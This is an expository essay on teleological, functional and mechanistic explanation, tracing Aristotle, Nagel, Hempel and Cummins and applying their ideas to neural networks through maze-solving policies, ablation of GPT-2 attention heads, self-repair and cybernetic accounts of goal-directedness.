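# Teleological and Functional Explanation of Artificial Agents

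## Final causes, functions and mechanisms

A teleological explanation accounts for something by the end or goal it serves. The name comes from *telos*, Greek for "end". McDonough (2020) gives everyday examples: children go to zoos to see animals, hippos lie in mud to cool themselves, and lions' teeth are for tearing flesh.

People now talk about artificial intelligence in the same way. They say that a chess program is trying to win, or that a component inside a language model keeps track of the subject of the sentence. Such remarks sound like explanations, and engineers act on them when they decide whether to trust a system or where to look for a fault. Philosophers have long asked whether remarks like these are literally true and whether they add anything to a full account of the machinery, and they worked out most of the available answers while thinking about animals and their organs.

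### Aristotle's teeth

Aristotle thought that knowing a thing requires grasping its cause, and "cause" had a broader meaning for him than it does now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* treats each kind of cause as the answer to a different question. A molar's material cause is what it consists of, its formal cause is what it essentially is, and its efficient cause is where the change that produced it began. The efficient cause is the nearest of the four to the modern sense of the word. The final cause is what the molar is good for, or, in the words of Aristotle's *Physics*, "that for the sake of which" a thing is done.

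Aristotle uses teeth as an example. Front teeth grow sharp, which suits tearing, and molars grow broad, which suits grinding. He imagines an opponent who explains this the way everyone explains rain. Warm air rises, cools, turns to water and falls. The corn may grow as a result, but it does not rain for the sake of the corn. Teeth, too, may come up as they do through material processes alone, and the animals whose teeth happen to come up well are the ones that survive. Aristotle replies that coincidence cannot account for regularity. Teeth come up in the useful arrangement again and again, and attributing their fit with the animal's needs to luck leaves that fit unexplained. He holds that teeth grow this way for the sake of biting and chewing, which is good for the animal.

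This is an argument to the best explanation, so it stands only until someone finds a better explanation, as Darwin did. Aristotle's ancient opponent appealed to survival but not to inheritance. Once inheritance is added, the regularity that Aristotle demanded follows without any appeal to ends.

Aristotle's view does not put minds into nature, and it is less mystical than its reputation. His model is a craft such as bronze-casting. Each step (making the mould, melting the metal, pouring it) is for the sake of the statue, and one can describe the steps without mentioning what any particular sculptor believes or wants. Final causes are also compatible with material ones. An animal cannot have teeth unless certain material processes take place, and Aristotle counts those processes as what the end requires. The part of the view that has aged worst is probably his insistence that an end must be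 something good, which many modern accounts of purpose try to do without.

### The trouble with ends

McDonough (2011), in *The Heyday of Teleology and Early Modern Philosophy*, shows that seventeenth-century mechanists kept much of the teleology that, in the textbook story, science threw out. The textbook story is partly right, since the "mechanism" of Descartes and Boyle, which tried to explain all change by the motion and contact of matter, arose largely as a reaction against Aristotle's formal and final causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Descartes excluded final causes from physics out of modesty, because he thought it rash to suppose himself capable of investigating God's purposes. Robert Boyle found this overcautious. He argued that God could surely arrange matter so that every part of the world-machine worked towards the ends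 He had designed, without the parts knowing or intending anything.

Most of these writers gave up the idea that mindless things have ends of their own. They held that a kidney has a purpose in the way a hammer does, because an intelligent maker gave it one. Such a purpose is derived, whereas an intrinsic purpose is one that a thing has in its own right. This view of kidneys depends on theology, but machines do have makers, which is one reason the distinction between derived and intrinsic purpose matters again.

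Spinoza objected more radically that explanation by ends turns the order of nature upside down, by treating what comes last as though it came first. Tugby, in *Teleology*, reports the suggestion that the modern worry about backward causation began here. The worry is that causes come before their effects, but explanations by purpose seem to run the other way. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, asks how filtering blood can explain why a kidney is there, when the kidney must be in the body before it can filter any. Zerella (2025), in *Teleological Explanations*, makes the same point about the heart, which begins to form in the embryo before there is blood to pump. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed backward causation among four reasons why purposes remain controversial in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the others were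 that talk of purposes brings in a special life-force, conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and credits mindless things with minds.

The puzzle is easy to resolve for human action. Someone who exercises for the sake of health acts on a thought about health, and the thought exists before the exercise. McDonough gives the example of a child who goes to the kitchen for a cookie when there are none. The trip still makes sense, which is good evidence that a cookie didn't cause it. Tugby makes a similar reply about artifacts. A knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future event that could affect the past. Whatever makes it true that the knife is for cutting must lie in the present or the past.

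Organs are harder to explain because, unless a god designed them, nobody intended them to do anything. The usual explanation appeals to ancestry. Hearts in earlier animals pumped blood, which helped those animals survive and breed, and that is part of why there are hearts today. Their thumping noise made no such contribution. Zerella objects that an animal's heart is supposed to pump that animal's blood, which no ancestor's heart ever did. One could reply that the goal is pumping in general, but the philosopher Lowell Nissen objects that this is an abstract type, and abstract types do not cause anything. His objection is weaker than it seems, because the causes were particular, concrete acts of pumping in the past, and the general description only groups them with the pumping that goes on now. Still, Zerella is right that the pumping a heart does today did not help to build it, so anyone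 who wants a present goal to be a cause will have to find one elsewhere.

Mayr held that a goal-directed process follows a program, written in DNA and sometimes modified by learning, which encodes the endpoint and exists before the process starts. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the notion of a genetic program is questionable, but the general form of Mayr's explanation is sound, because if something already present encodes the end, causes still come before their effects.

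The worry about backward causation defeats only a crude reading of final causes, on which a future event causes a present one. But anyone who explains a thing by its end must still say which present or past facts talk of ends stands for. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, with whom much of the modern debate begins, tried to do this by showing that such talk reduces to ordinary causal statements.

### Wholes with goals, parts with functions

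People often confuse two claims about purpose. A goal ascription is the claim that a whole system is directed at some outcome, while a function ascription is the claim that a part, or a whole artifact, has the job of producing some effect. Tugby's thermostat, for example, is arguably a goal-directed system, and the metal strip inside it has the function of gauging temperature. The strip bends, but it is not directed at a warm room or any other outcome.

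Okasha distinguishes functions from goals by noting that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Goals belong to behaviour and to the things that behave, so one can restate "the goal of the swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate" as "the swallow's goal is to reach a warmer climate" without changing the meaning. Statements about functions cannot always be restated in this way.

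Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, but Wright said its function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks Wright got the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. He still agrees that the goal and the function can differ.

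Whole artifacts are the confusing case because they can have both a function and a goal. A thermostat's function is to keep people comfortable, which is why they bought it. It does this by holding a temperature, which is its goal if it has one. A chair has a function but no goal. Failing to reach a goal also differs from failing to perform a function. A fox that misses a rabbit has not reached its goal, but there may be nothing wrong with the fox. A kidney that does not filter blood is malfunctioning, because it is not doing what it is supposed to do, and that requires a standard beyond what the kidney actually does. One of the hardest questions about functions is where such a standard could come from when there is no manufacturer. Tugby argues that functions ultimately depend on the goals of the systems that contain them. Several of Tugby's opponents think they can explain functions without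 mentioning goals.

### Explaining by mechanism

A mechanistic explanation cites parts, their activities and their organisation, without mentioning ends. *Thinking About Mechanisms*, by Machamer, Darden and Craver, started much of the recent literature with its definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities, organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Many philosophers now prefer a more minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. This definition deliberately omits an earlier one's reference to a structure "performing a function", in order to include mechanisms that serve no end.

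The greenhouse effect is a mechanism. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, which gives off infrared radiation. Certain gases absorb this radiation, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. This explains a great deal without assigning the greenhouse effect a purpose.

It is less clear that mechanistic explanations leave out ends altogether. Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and the choice of phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. An explanation of how the heart pumps includes the valves and ignores the noise. Choosing to explain the pumping need not depend on a judgement about what hearts are for, though it can seem to. A doctor with a stethoscope may want to explain the noise instead, and can identify its mechanism in the same way.

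Functional explanation cites what a part does within a larger system. It overlaps with both of the other kinds of explanation, which causes a good deal of confusion. For example, "it pumps blood" can answer three different questions about the heart, and it means something different in each case. As an answer to "Why is it there?", it is a claim about what earlier hearts did. As part of the answer to "How does the body get oxygen to its tissues?", it describes what the heart contributes now, whatever its history; a heart assembled in a laboratory yesterday would contribute just as much. As an answer to "What is it for?", it sets a standard that a diseased heart fails to meet.

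Theories of function differ on which of these questions to put first. Wright based his theory on why a thing is there. Robert Cummins objected in 1975 that function statements are meant to explain what the whole can do, not why a part is present.

### A network in a maze

Applying these ideas to artificial systems requires some terms from machine learning. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and the values the units take for a given input are the network's activations. Training by gradient descent starts with roughly random weights and a measure of error. At each of many steps, a procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In supervised learning, the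 error is the distance between the network's outputs and correct answers that people have supplied. Reinforcement learning replaces the correct answers with a numerical reward for the results of the system's actions, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. A large language model is a very large neural network trained first to predict the next piece of a text, and usually trained further to be useful as an assistant or agent.

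Interpretability research tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. The most relevant branch here is mechanistic interpretability. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it, this branch looks for mechanisms in exactly the sense above. The field is young, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it largely a qualitative science that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws.

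A simplified example is a small network trained by reinforcement learning to steer through a maze to a coin. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and outputs a move, and in training it got a reward whenever it reached the coin. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the inner workings of a closely similar real network, which has 3.5 million weights and looks for cheese instead of a coin.

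One can describe such a network by its weights and activations. At a single stage about halfway through the cheese network, each picture produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Someone with all the weights could calculate every move the network will make without mentioning cheese. This description is complete but nearly useless for understanding the network. It is not yet a mechanistic explanation either, because a list of numbers does not identify the working parts or show how they fit together.

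The network can also be described by the functions of its parts. Among the 128 grids, Mini and colleagues found eleven whose high values were where the cheese was. To test whether these grids carried the cheese's location, they overwrote them with values from a different maze. The network's preferred move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This is decent evidence that the eleven grids affect the network's moves mainly by carrying the location of the cheese. The 11% suggests that they carry a little else too, and further tests pointed to other parts, still unidentified, that also carry the location. Functions are part of research like this from the start. Interpretability researchers commonly say that networks contain "features", and Williams and colleagues point out that this treats features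 as representations, which are internal components whose function is to encode something about the outside world.

One can also say that the network is trying to reach the coin. This description leaves out the network's internals and would fit a network with quite different ones. It is the description most people would use first, and it makes the network's behaviour easy to predict. If one corridor is blocked, for example, the network will probably take another. But the description goes beyond the training record. If the coin always lay in the same corner during training, "it is trying to reach that corner" fits the record equally well, and only moving the coin could distinguish the two descriptions.

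Nobody doubts that the weights exist and produce the moves, but whether the goal and the functions are real is less clear. One question is what would make "its goal is to reach the coin" true and not just a convenient way of talking. The answer might lie in the network's behaviour, its training, its makers' plans or the perspective of whoever is predicting it. Another question is what the goal, if it is real, explains that the 3.5 million weights do not.

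## Ernest Nagel's account of functional explanation

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, thought that statements about functions could be restated in terms of ordinary causes and conditions. In his view, a biologist who says that the function of the heart is to pump blood is therefore not attributing purposes to nature. His 1961 book *The Structure of Science* gives a method for restating such claims. If the method works, describing the functions of hearts, or of parts of a neural network, adds no new kind of fact to a description of their mechanisms.

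### The 1961 translation

Nagel relied on a theory of explanation that was standard at the time, the deductive-nomological model (*nomos* is Greek for "law"). According to this model, one explains a fact by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. For example, a copper pipe grew longer because someone heated it and copper expands when heated. Nagel thought that function ascriptions are abbreviated explanations of the same kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he held that these ascriptions explain why a part is present in the system that contains it.

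The recipe has five terms. Suppose someone says that part A has the function of enabling a system S, which has organisation C, to carry out a process P in environment E. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, quotes Nagel's expansion of this statement, which comes to a three-line argument:

1. Every S with organisation C, in environment E, carries out P.
2. If an S with organisation C, in environment E, lacks A, it does not carry out P.
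3. So every S with organisation C, in environment E, has A.

Nagel's example was chlorophyll. S is a plant, C is the way green plants are built, and E is a place with water, carbon dioxide and sunlight. A is chlorophyll and P is photosynthesis. Green plants in such places photosynthesise (line 1), and without chlorophyll they would not (line 2), so they have chlorophyll. The argument is valid because if a green plant in a suitable place had no chlorophyll, line 1 would imply that it photosynthesises and line 2 that it doesn't.

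The original statement contained the word "function", but none of the three lines contains it, or "purpose", or "in order to". Most of the content is in line 2, so Nagel could also say in one sentence that the presence of chlorophyll is a necessary condition for photosynthesis in plants. He concluded that the meaning of the function ascription is "fully conveyed by another statement that is not explicitly teleological".

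If P could be any process, Nagel's translation would make producing heart sounds a function of the heart, since a beating heart is necessary for heart sounds as well as for circulation. Nagel therefore required P to contribute to a goal of the larger system, because biologists attribute functions relative to such goals. He used "goal" to mean a characteristic activity such as survival or reproduction, without implying that anything has the goal in mind. This requirement excludes heart sounds, which do not contribute to survival as circulation does. But the translation is then free of purposes only if "goal" can be defined without them, and Nagel needed a separate theory of goal-directed systems to show that it can.

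The restriction may also exclude too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical species of bird whose wings no longer help it survive, perhaps because a new predator hunts in the air. Biologists would presumably still want to say what the wings do for flight. Nagel's account implies that the wings have lost their function, even though neither the wings nor the flying has changed.

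### Hempel's dilemma

Carl Hempel, one of the founders of the deductive model, had already argued in 1959 that functional explanations fail by its standards. He and Nagel both began from a scientific practice that McLaughlin (2000), in *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*, describes as studying a part through its role in keeping a larger system going. McLaughlin notes that this can run in either direction. A biologist can start with mitochondria and ask what they do for the cell, or start with the cell's supply of energy and look for the structure responsible. Nobody disputes that this is a good way to make discoveries, but Hempel questioned whether the result explains why the structure is there.

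His reconstruction of such an explanation goes roughly as follows. An animal is working properly. It can work properly only if nutrients reach its tissues and waste leaves them. A heartbeat would bring this about. Therefore the animal has a heartbeat. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might move the nutrients and waste. Similarly, if a room is bright enough to read in and a desk lamp would make it so, it doesn't follow that the room has a desk lamp, because the light might come from a window. Philosophers call the window a functional equivalent of the lamp, meaning a different item that would do the same job.

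The argument is invalid unless one strengthens a premise to say that *only* a heartbeat would meet the animal's needs. But that stronger premise is false, since surgeons have kept people alive with artificial pumps. Hempel concluded that functional explanations help scientists discover things but do not explain them.

Nagel's line 2 is the strengthened premise, so his argument is valid, but that premise is open to question. One of his several replies, in 1961, was that chlorophyll is, as far as anyone knows, necessary for photosynthesis in green plants. Cummins calls this reply "rather curious" and points out that it fails for other examples. Hearts, a more typical case, have working substitutes.

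Nagel also said that he was concerned with the living things that actually exist, not with everything that is logically possible. But some actual living things have artificial hearts. Wouters (1999), in *Explanation Without A Cause*, attributes to him the more ambitious reply that there are no functional equivalents once one describes the organisation and the environment in enough detail. For example, insects carry oxygen through air tubes and sponges use currents of water, but neither method would work in an animal built like a vertebrate. Wouters objects that the details needed to exclude every alternative will often include the thing to be explained. In the extreme case, the "law" is that all vertebrates that circulate blood circulate blood. He adds that biologists who study functions learn that different organisms meet the same need in different ways, and a theory that excludes functional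 equivalents cannot accommodate this.

In 1977 Nagel offered another reply, comparing functional equivalents with the many possible causes of a death. People can die in many ways, yet a doctor can still find out, often easily, what killed a particular person. This is true, but it helps Nagel less than it seems to, because the doctor identifies the cause by examining the body rather than deducing it from the fact that the person is dead. Nagel's argument was supposed to deduce the presence of a heart from the fact that blood circulates.

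### Two kidneys

Restricting line 2 to normal circumstances might be enough to save Nagel's account. Among vertebrates at the present stage of evolution, on whom no surgeon has operated, there is no circulation without a heart. Cummins considers this the most promising defence of Nagel but rejects it, using his own kidneys as a counterexample. The function of his left kidney, he says, is to remove waste from his blood, but if someone took it out, his right kidney would do this instead. His left kidney is therefore not necessary in normal circumstances. It would become necessary only if something went badly wrong with the right one, and even then a dialysis machine might replace it.

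A defender could say that the function belongs to the pair, and that a single kidney has it only when the other is missing. Cummins asks us to imagine scientists who had discovered only the left kidney. On this view, everything they said about its function would have been false, even if they had described perfectly how it filters blood, which is hard to accept. He also mentions mechanisms that are duplicated in the two hemispheres of the brain. One could in principle specify when a duplicated mechanism would be necessary. Neuroscientists can't do this in most cases, but they still have good evidence about what some of these mechanisms are for.

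Cummins has a deeper objection, which would apply even if every part of the body were irreplaceable. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain its height. Similarly, photosynthesis is good evidence that a plant contains chlorophyll, because the best explanation of photosynthesis requires chlorophyll, but photosynthesis isn't why the chlorophyll is there. Cummins thinks that Nagel and Hempel mistook a legitimate inference *to* an explanation for the explanation itself. He proposes that the heart's pumping helps to explain circulation rather than the heart's presence.

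This diagnosis of the 1961 account is right only in part.

The shadow example is equally a problem for the deductive model itself, because that model never required the premises of an explanation to cite causes. Many philosophers have since given up the model. Nagel kept it, but he later said more clearly what kind of explanation a function provides.

### The 1977 lectures

Nagel returned to the subject in two Dewey Lectures at Columbia in March 1977. One was on goal-directed processes, and the other, on functions, was published as *Functional Explanations in Biology* (Nagel, 1977). In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, his former student Patrick Suppes (2012) goes through the views Nagel examined there.

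Nagel described one use of the word "function" as "teleologically neutral". Physicists can speak of the function of mass in the motion of a body without suggesting that mass is for anything. The biologists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert used the word similarly for organisms. Gray jays, for example, have large mucus glands and use the mucus to glue food into lumps that stick to branches. Bock and von Wahlert held that this use is the glands' biological role, and that once it is described there is nothing further to say about what the glands are for. Nagel had few objections to the neutral use, but he thought that biologists who say fish have gills in order to obtain oxygen usually mean more than this. He adopted a goal-supporting view, on which a part's function is an effect that contributes to a goal of the system that contains it.

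The philosopher Michael Ruse tried to show that Nagel's approach leads to absurd results. Suppose that long hair on dogs harbours fleas, and that dogs are goal-directed systems whose goal is survival. Ruse thought Nagel would have to conclude that harbouring fleas is a function of the hair. Nagel replied that an effect of the hair is one of its functions only if it helps to maintain the dog. If fleas turned out to give dogs immunity to some disease, harbouring them could be a function of long hair, but that conclusion would no longer sound absurd.

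The reply works against Ruse, but Nagel admitted that if a system has many goals, every effect that contributes to any of them seems to count as a function. Suppes thinks Nagel was too pessimistic about this difficulty, because scientists in a developed field consider only a short list of effects. In mechanics, for example, they ignore most of a moving body's history. But this answer makes a part's functions depend on what scientists have chosen to study, whereas Nagel wanted them to depend on the system's goals.

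Nagel also held in 1977 that functional explanations are not causal. This is easy to confuse with the claim that a use of "function" is not teleological.

"Not causal" means that the function ascription does not cite a cause of the part's presence. Photosynthesis is an effect of the chlorophyll in a leaf and did not put it there. The ascription still involves causation, because chlorophyll helps to bring about photosynthesis, but it describes chlorophyll's effects, not its origins. "Not teleological" means that the statement does not imply that the effect serves an end. The neutral statement about the jay's glands is neither causal nor teleological in these senses. "Fish have gills in order to obtain oxygen", as Nagel understood it, is teleological because it presupposes a goal, but not causal, because the oxygen a fish obtains did not produce its gills.

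According to Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Nagel distinguished functional explanations from explanations of goal-directed behavior. He saw the latter as ordinary causal explanations, which cite the processes that make a system reach or maintain a certain state.

It is less clear whether Nagel had changed his mind about what a function explains. In the formula Suppes quotes in his review, which is almost the same as before, an item has the function of making a system able to do something in a given environment over a given period. Wouters treats the 1961 and 1977 versions as a single theory, on which to explain is to infer. In 1961, however, Nagel was explaining the presence of chlorophyll. By 1977 he was saying that function ascriptions can explain the effects of a feature, and that the study of effects is as respectable as the study of causes. This doesn't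 contradict his earlier view, since the argument for the presence of chlorophyll had never been causal, but it is a substantial change of emphasis. If a function ascription describes the effects of chlorophyll, it most obviously helps explain photosynthesis, which is close to what Cummins had said two years earlier.

### Removing parts of a neural network

Nagel's line 2 also describes an experiment, which is to remove A and see whether P stops. Biologists can rarely perform it cleanly, because removing an organ disturbs much else. It is easy in a neural network, where researchers can switch off one component, leave every weight unchanged, run the network on thousands of inputs and then switch the component back on. They call this ablation. Here S is the network, C is its architecture and weights, E is a type of input, A is the component and P is some ability.

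*Interpretability in the Wild*, an influential 2022 study of this kind by Kevin Wang and colleagues, examined how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Anna". GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by present standards. It has 144 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Wang and colleagues measured the model's ability at this task by subtracting its score for the wrong name from its score for the right one.

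They traced the ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that one of the names occurs twice, and others use this information to make later heads attend less to the repeated name. Three more heads, called name movers, then copy the other name to the end of the sentence, which raises the score of the correct answer.

To check that they had found all the important heads, Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers together, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with other names. This erases the information about Anna and Tom without giving the rest of the network highly unusual inputs. The difference in scores fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which had contributed much less before, had taken over the copying. They called these heads backup name movers.

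Applied literally, Nagel's test implies that the three name movers do not have the function of supplying the name, even as a group. They raise the same problem as Cummins's left kidney, but in one respect they are a better counterexample. Nagel could dismiss artificial hearts as foreign additions, and he could hope that a fuller description of the organisation would rule out the alternatives. But nobody added the backups to GPT-2, and the full description of its organisation, which its weights provide, includes them.

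One can defend a version of line 2 by asking whether a part is necessary once certain other parts are gone. Wang and colleagues used a similar test to check whether each of their 26 heads belonged on the list. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make losing that head matter. Cummins thought neuroscientists could seldom specify such conditions for the brain, but in a network one can find them by trial. However, this test doesn't distinguish the name movers from their backups. It can show that a backup would matter in a damaged network, but the question was usually which heads do the copying in the intact network.

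The researchers also tested sufficiency, the other side of Hempel's dilemma, by keeping the 26 heads and averaging out the other attention heads. The model retained 87% of the original difference in scores, which is evidence that the 26 are nearly sufficient, given the rest of the model. The result doesn't show that no other heads could have done the same job.

### What self-repair consists of

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend too heavily on any of them. Later work made this less likely as a general explanation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied a model with seven billion weights that had been trained without dropout. When they removed whole layers of attention heads, later layers compensated.

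Researchers now call this compensation self-repair. They measure it by comparing a head's direct effect with how much the score falls when the head is removed. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the final score, leaving aside its influence on later parts. If a head adds 2 points directly but removing it lowers the score by only half a point, the later parts have made up the other 1.5. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families and sizes of model. It was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from one text to the next, sometimes overshooting.

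Much of this self-repair has little in common with a spare kidney. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to a routine rescaling step at the end of the network. Removing one component's output makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. This alone can restore up to about 30% of the lost direct effect, even though no other part has taken over the missing head's job. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word if it appeared earlier in the text and earlier parts of the network have already predicted it. When the name movers are removed, this head has less to suppress, so it lowers the right name's score less. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this effect.

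When removing part of a network causes only a small loss, the reason may be that another part does the same job, that a part that works against the answer has less to act on, or the arithmetic of rescaling. A small loss therefore does not establish that the network contains a functional equivalent, or that the removed part was idle. A large loss is not conclusive either, since the removal may have eliminated an ability by damaging processing on which everything else depends. Removal experiments are useful evidence about functions, but one also has to trace what the part does in the undamaged network, and the necessary condition then no longer defines the function.

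### What remains of Nagel's account

A claim of necessity is easier to defend when it concerns a type of job rather than a particular part. Wouters describes an argument by the physiologist August Krogh, who calculated that diffusion alone cannot supply oxygen to an animal whose inner organs are more than about a millimetre from the outside. A larger animal must therefore have some way of moving oxygen in bulk, whether by blood, air tubes or currents of water. A similar argument applies to GPT-2. In a model with its architecture, only attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. The name "Anna" comes early in the sentence and the answer comes at the end, so some head or series of heads must carry information about the name forward. One can deduce this before examining any heads, but not which heads are involved, just as Cummins says that one can deduce from circulation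 only that an animal has some kind of circulator, not that it has a heart.

Arguments like Krogh's also give some content to Nagel's idea of a functional explanation that is not causal. Wouters later defended such explanations in *Design Explanation* (2007). An animal that lives on land could not survive with gills in place of lungs. This does not explain how lungs arose, but it shows how one of the animal's traits limits the others. The comparison with the shadow is weaker here, because life on land severely limits which breathing organs an animal can have, while a shadow does not limit the building that casts it.

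*Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that Hempel's problem about alternatives also arises outside the deductive model. It affects theories that explain a trait by its etiological function, the effect for which selection retained it. Like Nagel's account, these theories have difficulty getting from a job to the particular thing that does it, because they must explain why the trait became common rather than another that would have done the same job.

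His goal-supporting view has fared better than his translation. The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021) describes recent work that revives it as a neglected third option, alongside causal-role functions and functions that come from past selection. Such a view doesn't require a part to be irreplaceable. A kidney can contribute to survival even if another kidney would have done so without it, and the name movers can contribute to finishing the sentence even though they have backups.

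But Nagel's view does need goals. In the name task, the suppressing head in GPT-2 works against the right answer, so relative to that task it resembles the fleas in the dog's coat. McDougall and colleagues found that across ordinary text the same suppression makes the model's predictions better calibrated, which resembles the case in which the fleas prevent disease. So on Nagel's view, whether suppression is the head's function or a nuisance depends on which goal the whole model has, if it has one.

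## Goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour

Nagel wanted to define "goal" without mentioning purposes, and he drew mostly on engineering to do it. During the Second World War, engineers were designing weapons that could follow a moving target, and it was natural to describe these weapons as pursuing something, as hunting animals do. This work led to the view that a system has a goal because of how it behaves, whatever it is made of. If that is right, a heron, a torpedo and a neural network can all have goals in the same sense.

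### Torpedoes and clocks

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object by recording what it does to its surroundings and how this depends on what the surroundings do to it, without considering its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event, such as a torpedo hitting a ship.

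They admitted that "can interpret" is vague and made it more precise using negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what it does next. For example, a machine that steers towards a lamp turns left when the lamp is to its left, and turns less sharply as the lamp comes into line. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way. The signals that guide the machine come from where the lamp is now, so no future event causes its present behaviour.

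"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not count a clock as purposeful, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition, even though its makers had a purpose. A gun is not purposeful either, since people can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is, and the paper calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful". The phrase is misleading, because it means only that reaching a target is part of how the torpedo itself performs, which is a weaker claim than that the torpedo has a purpose in its own right. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that the 1943 paper helped to start, never made sense of this difference.

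The feedback analysis predicts a particular kind of failure. A machine that overcorrects as it steers toward a lamp will swing past it, then back too far, in wider and wider swings until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that people with damage to the cerebellum do something very similar. When they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This similarity is the paper's best argument for describing animals and machines in the same terms.

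Fast movements fit this account less well. A snake strikes too quickly to correct its aim by sight, and the paper calls this purposeful behaviour without feedback, even though it has just suggested that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. Nahas thinks "feedback" has two senses here. The snake needs a signal from the frog to start the strike, whereas the torpedo needs signals all the way to the ship. Software can work either way. A program that reads a map once and then follows a fixed route works like the snake.

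### Nagel's three conditions

Nagel kept the aim of this account but described the behaviour more abstractly. His main example was the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives a simplified version in which the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it.

Nagel's first condition is that the system's behaviour is plastic, meaning that it can reach the goal state from different starting points or by different routes. For example, the water content of blood returns to 90% after a long drink and also after heavy sweating. The second condition is that the behaviour is persistent, meaning that the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal state.

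Suppose a person takes in water at a rate *d*, the muscles release it into the blood at a rate *m*, and the kidneys remove it at a rate *k*. The blood's water content is steady when *d* + *m* = *k*. If *d* goes up by 3 while *m* and *k* stay the same, the blood becomes too dilute. In the formal version that Tugby reconstructs, this is a "primary variation", a change in one variable that would take the system out of its goal state if nothing else changed. The system is goal-directed if the other variables then change enough to bring it back, for example if *k* goes up by 2 and *m* goes down by 1. Systems differ in how wide a range of primary variations they can make up for.

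Nagel's third condition is that the controlling variables are independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Chemistry does not require *k* to equal *d* + *m*, and the two may differ in a person with kidney disease. The rates match because of how a healthy body works.

### A thermostat, a ball and a maze

A thermostat set to 20 degrees meets all three conditions. It brings the room to 20 degrees from 12 or from 17, and if someone opens a window, it runs the heater for longer. The room's temperature and the heater's output are also independent, because with the wires cut, any temperature could occur with any output. Nagel made the same point about the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. When the governor is detached from the engine, any engine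 speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

A ball in a bowl meets the first two conditions almost as well. It settles at the bottom wherever it is released, and it rolls back if pushed up the side. But nobody thinks the ball is trying to get to the bottom, and the independence condition is meant to exclude it. The ball fails this condition because pushing it 3 centimetres up the side of a given bowl also fixes, by the laws of motion, the force that will pull it back. Without some such condition, Nagel said, "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, and the concept would not separate goal-directed processes from the rest.

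The coin-seeking maze network can start from many squares and take many routes, so its behaviour is plastic. It is also persistent, because the network receives a new picture at every step. If someone closes a corridor or moves the agent back three squares, the next picture shows the change, and the network can adjust its next move. An agent that had only memorised a list of moves would reach the coin in one maze, but it would walk into walls after a single push.

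The variables to check for independence are the layout of the maze and the network's move. No law of nature connects them. With random weights, the network might respond to any picture with any move, and training made its moves suit the mazes. The agent therefore has a goal in Nagel's sense, at least in mazes like those it was trained in. If it fails in very different mazes, it is goal-directed only within a limited range.

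### Being run by a program

Mayr located the goal inside the organism, in a program that exists before the goal-directed process begins. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes his proposal that "teleonomic", a replacement for "teleological", apply only to systems that run on "a program of coded information". According to Okasha, Mayr thought feedback only made such processes more precise. One biologist, in a text preserved in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), wrote that action based on the genetic code is "no more nor less purposive than the actions of a computer" with suitable programming.

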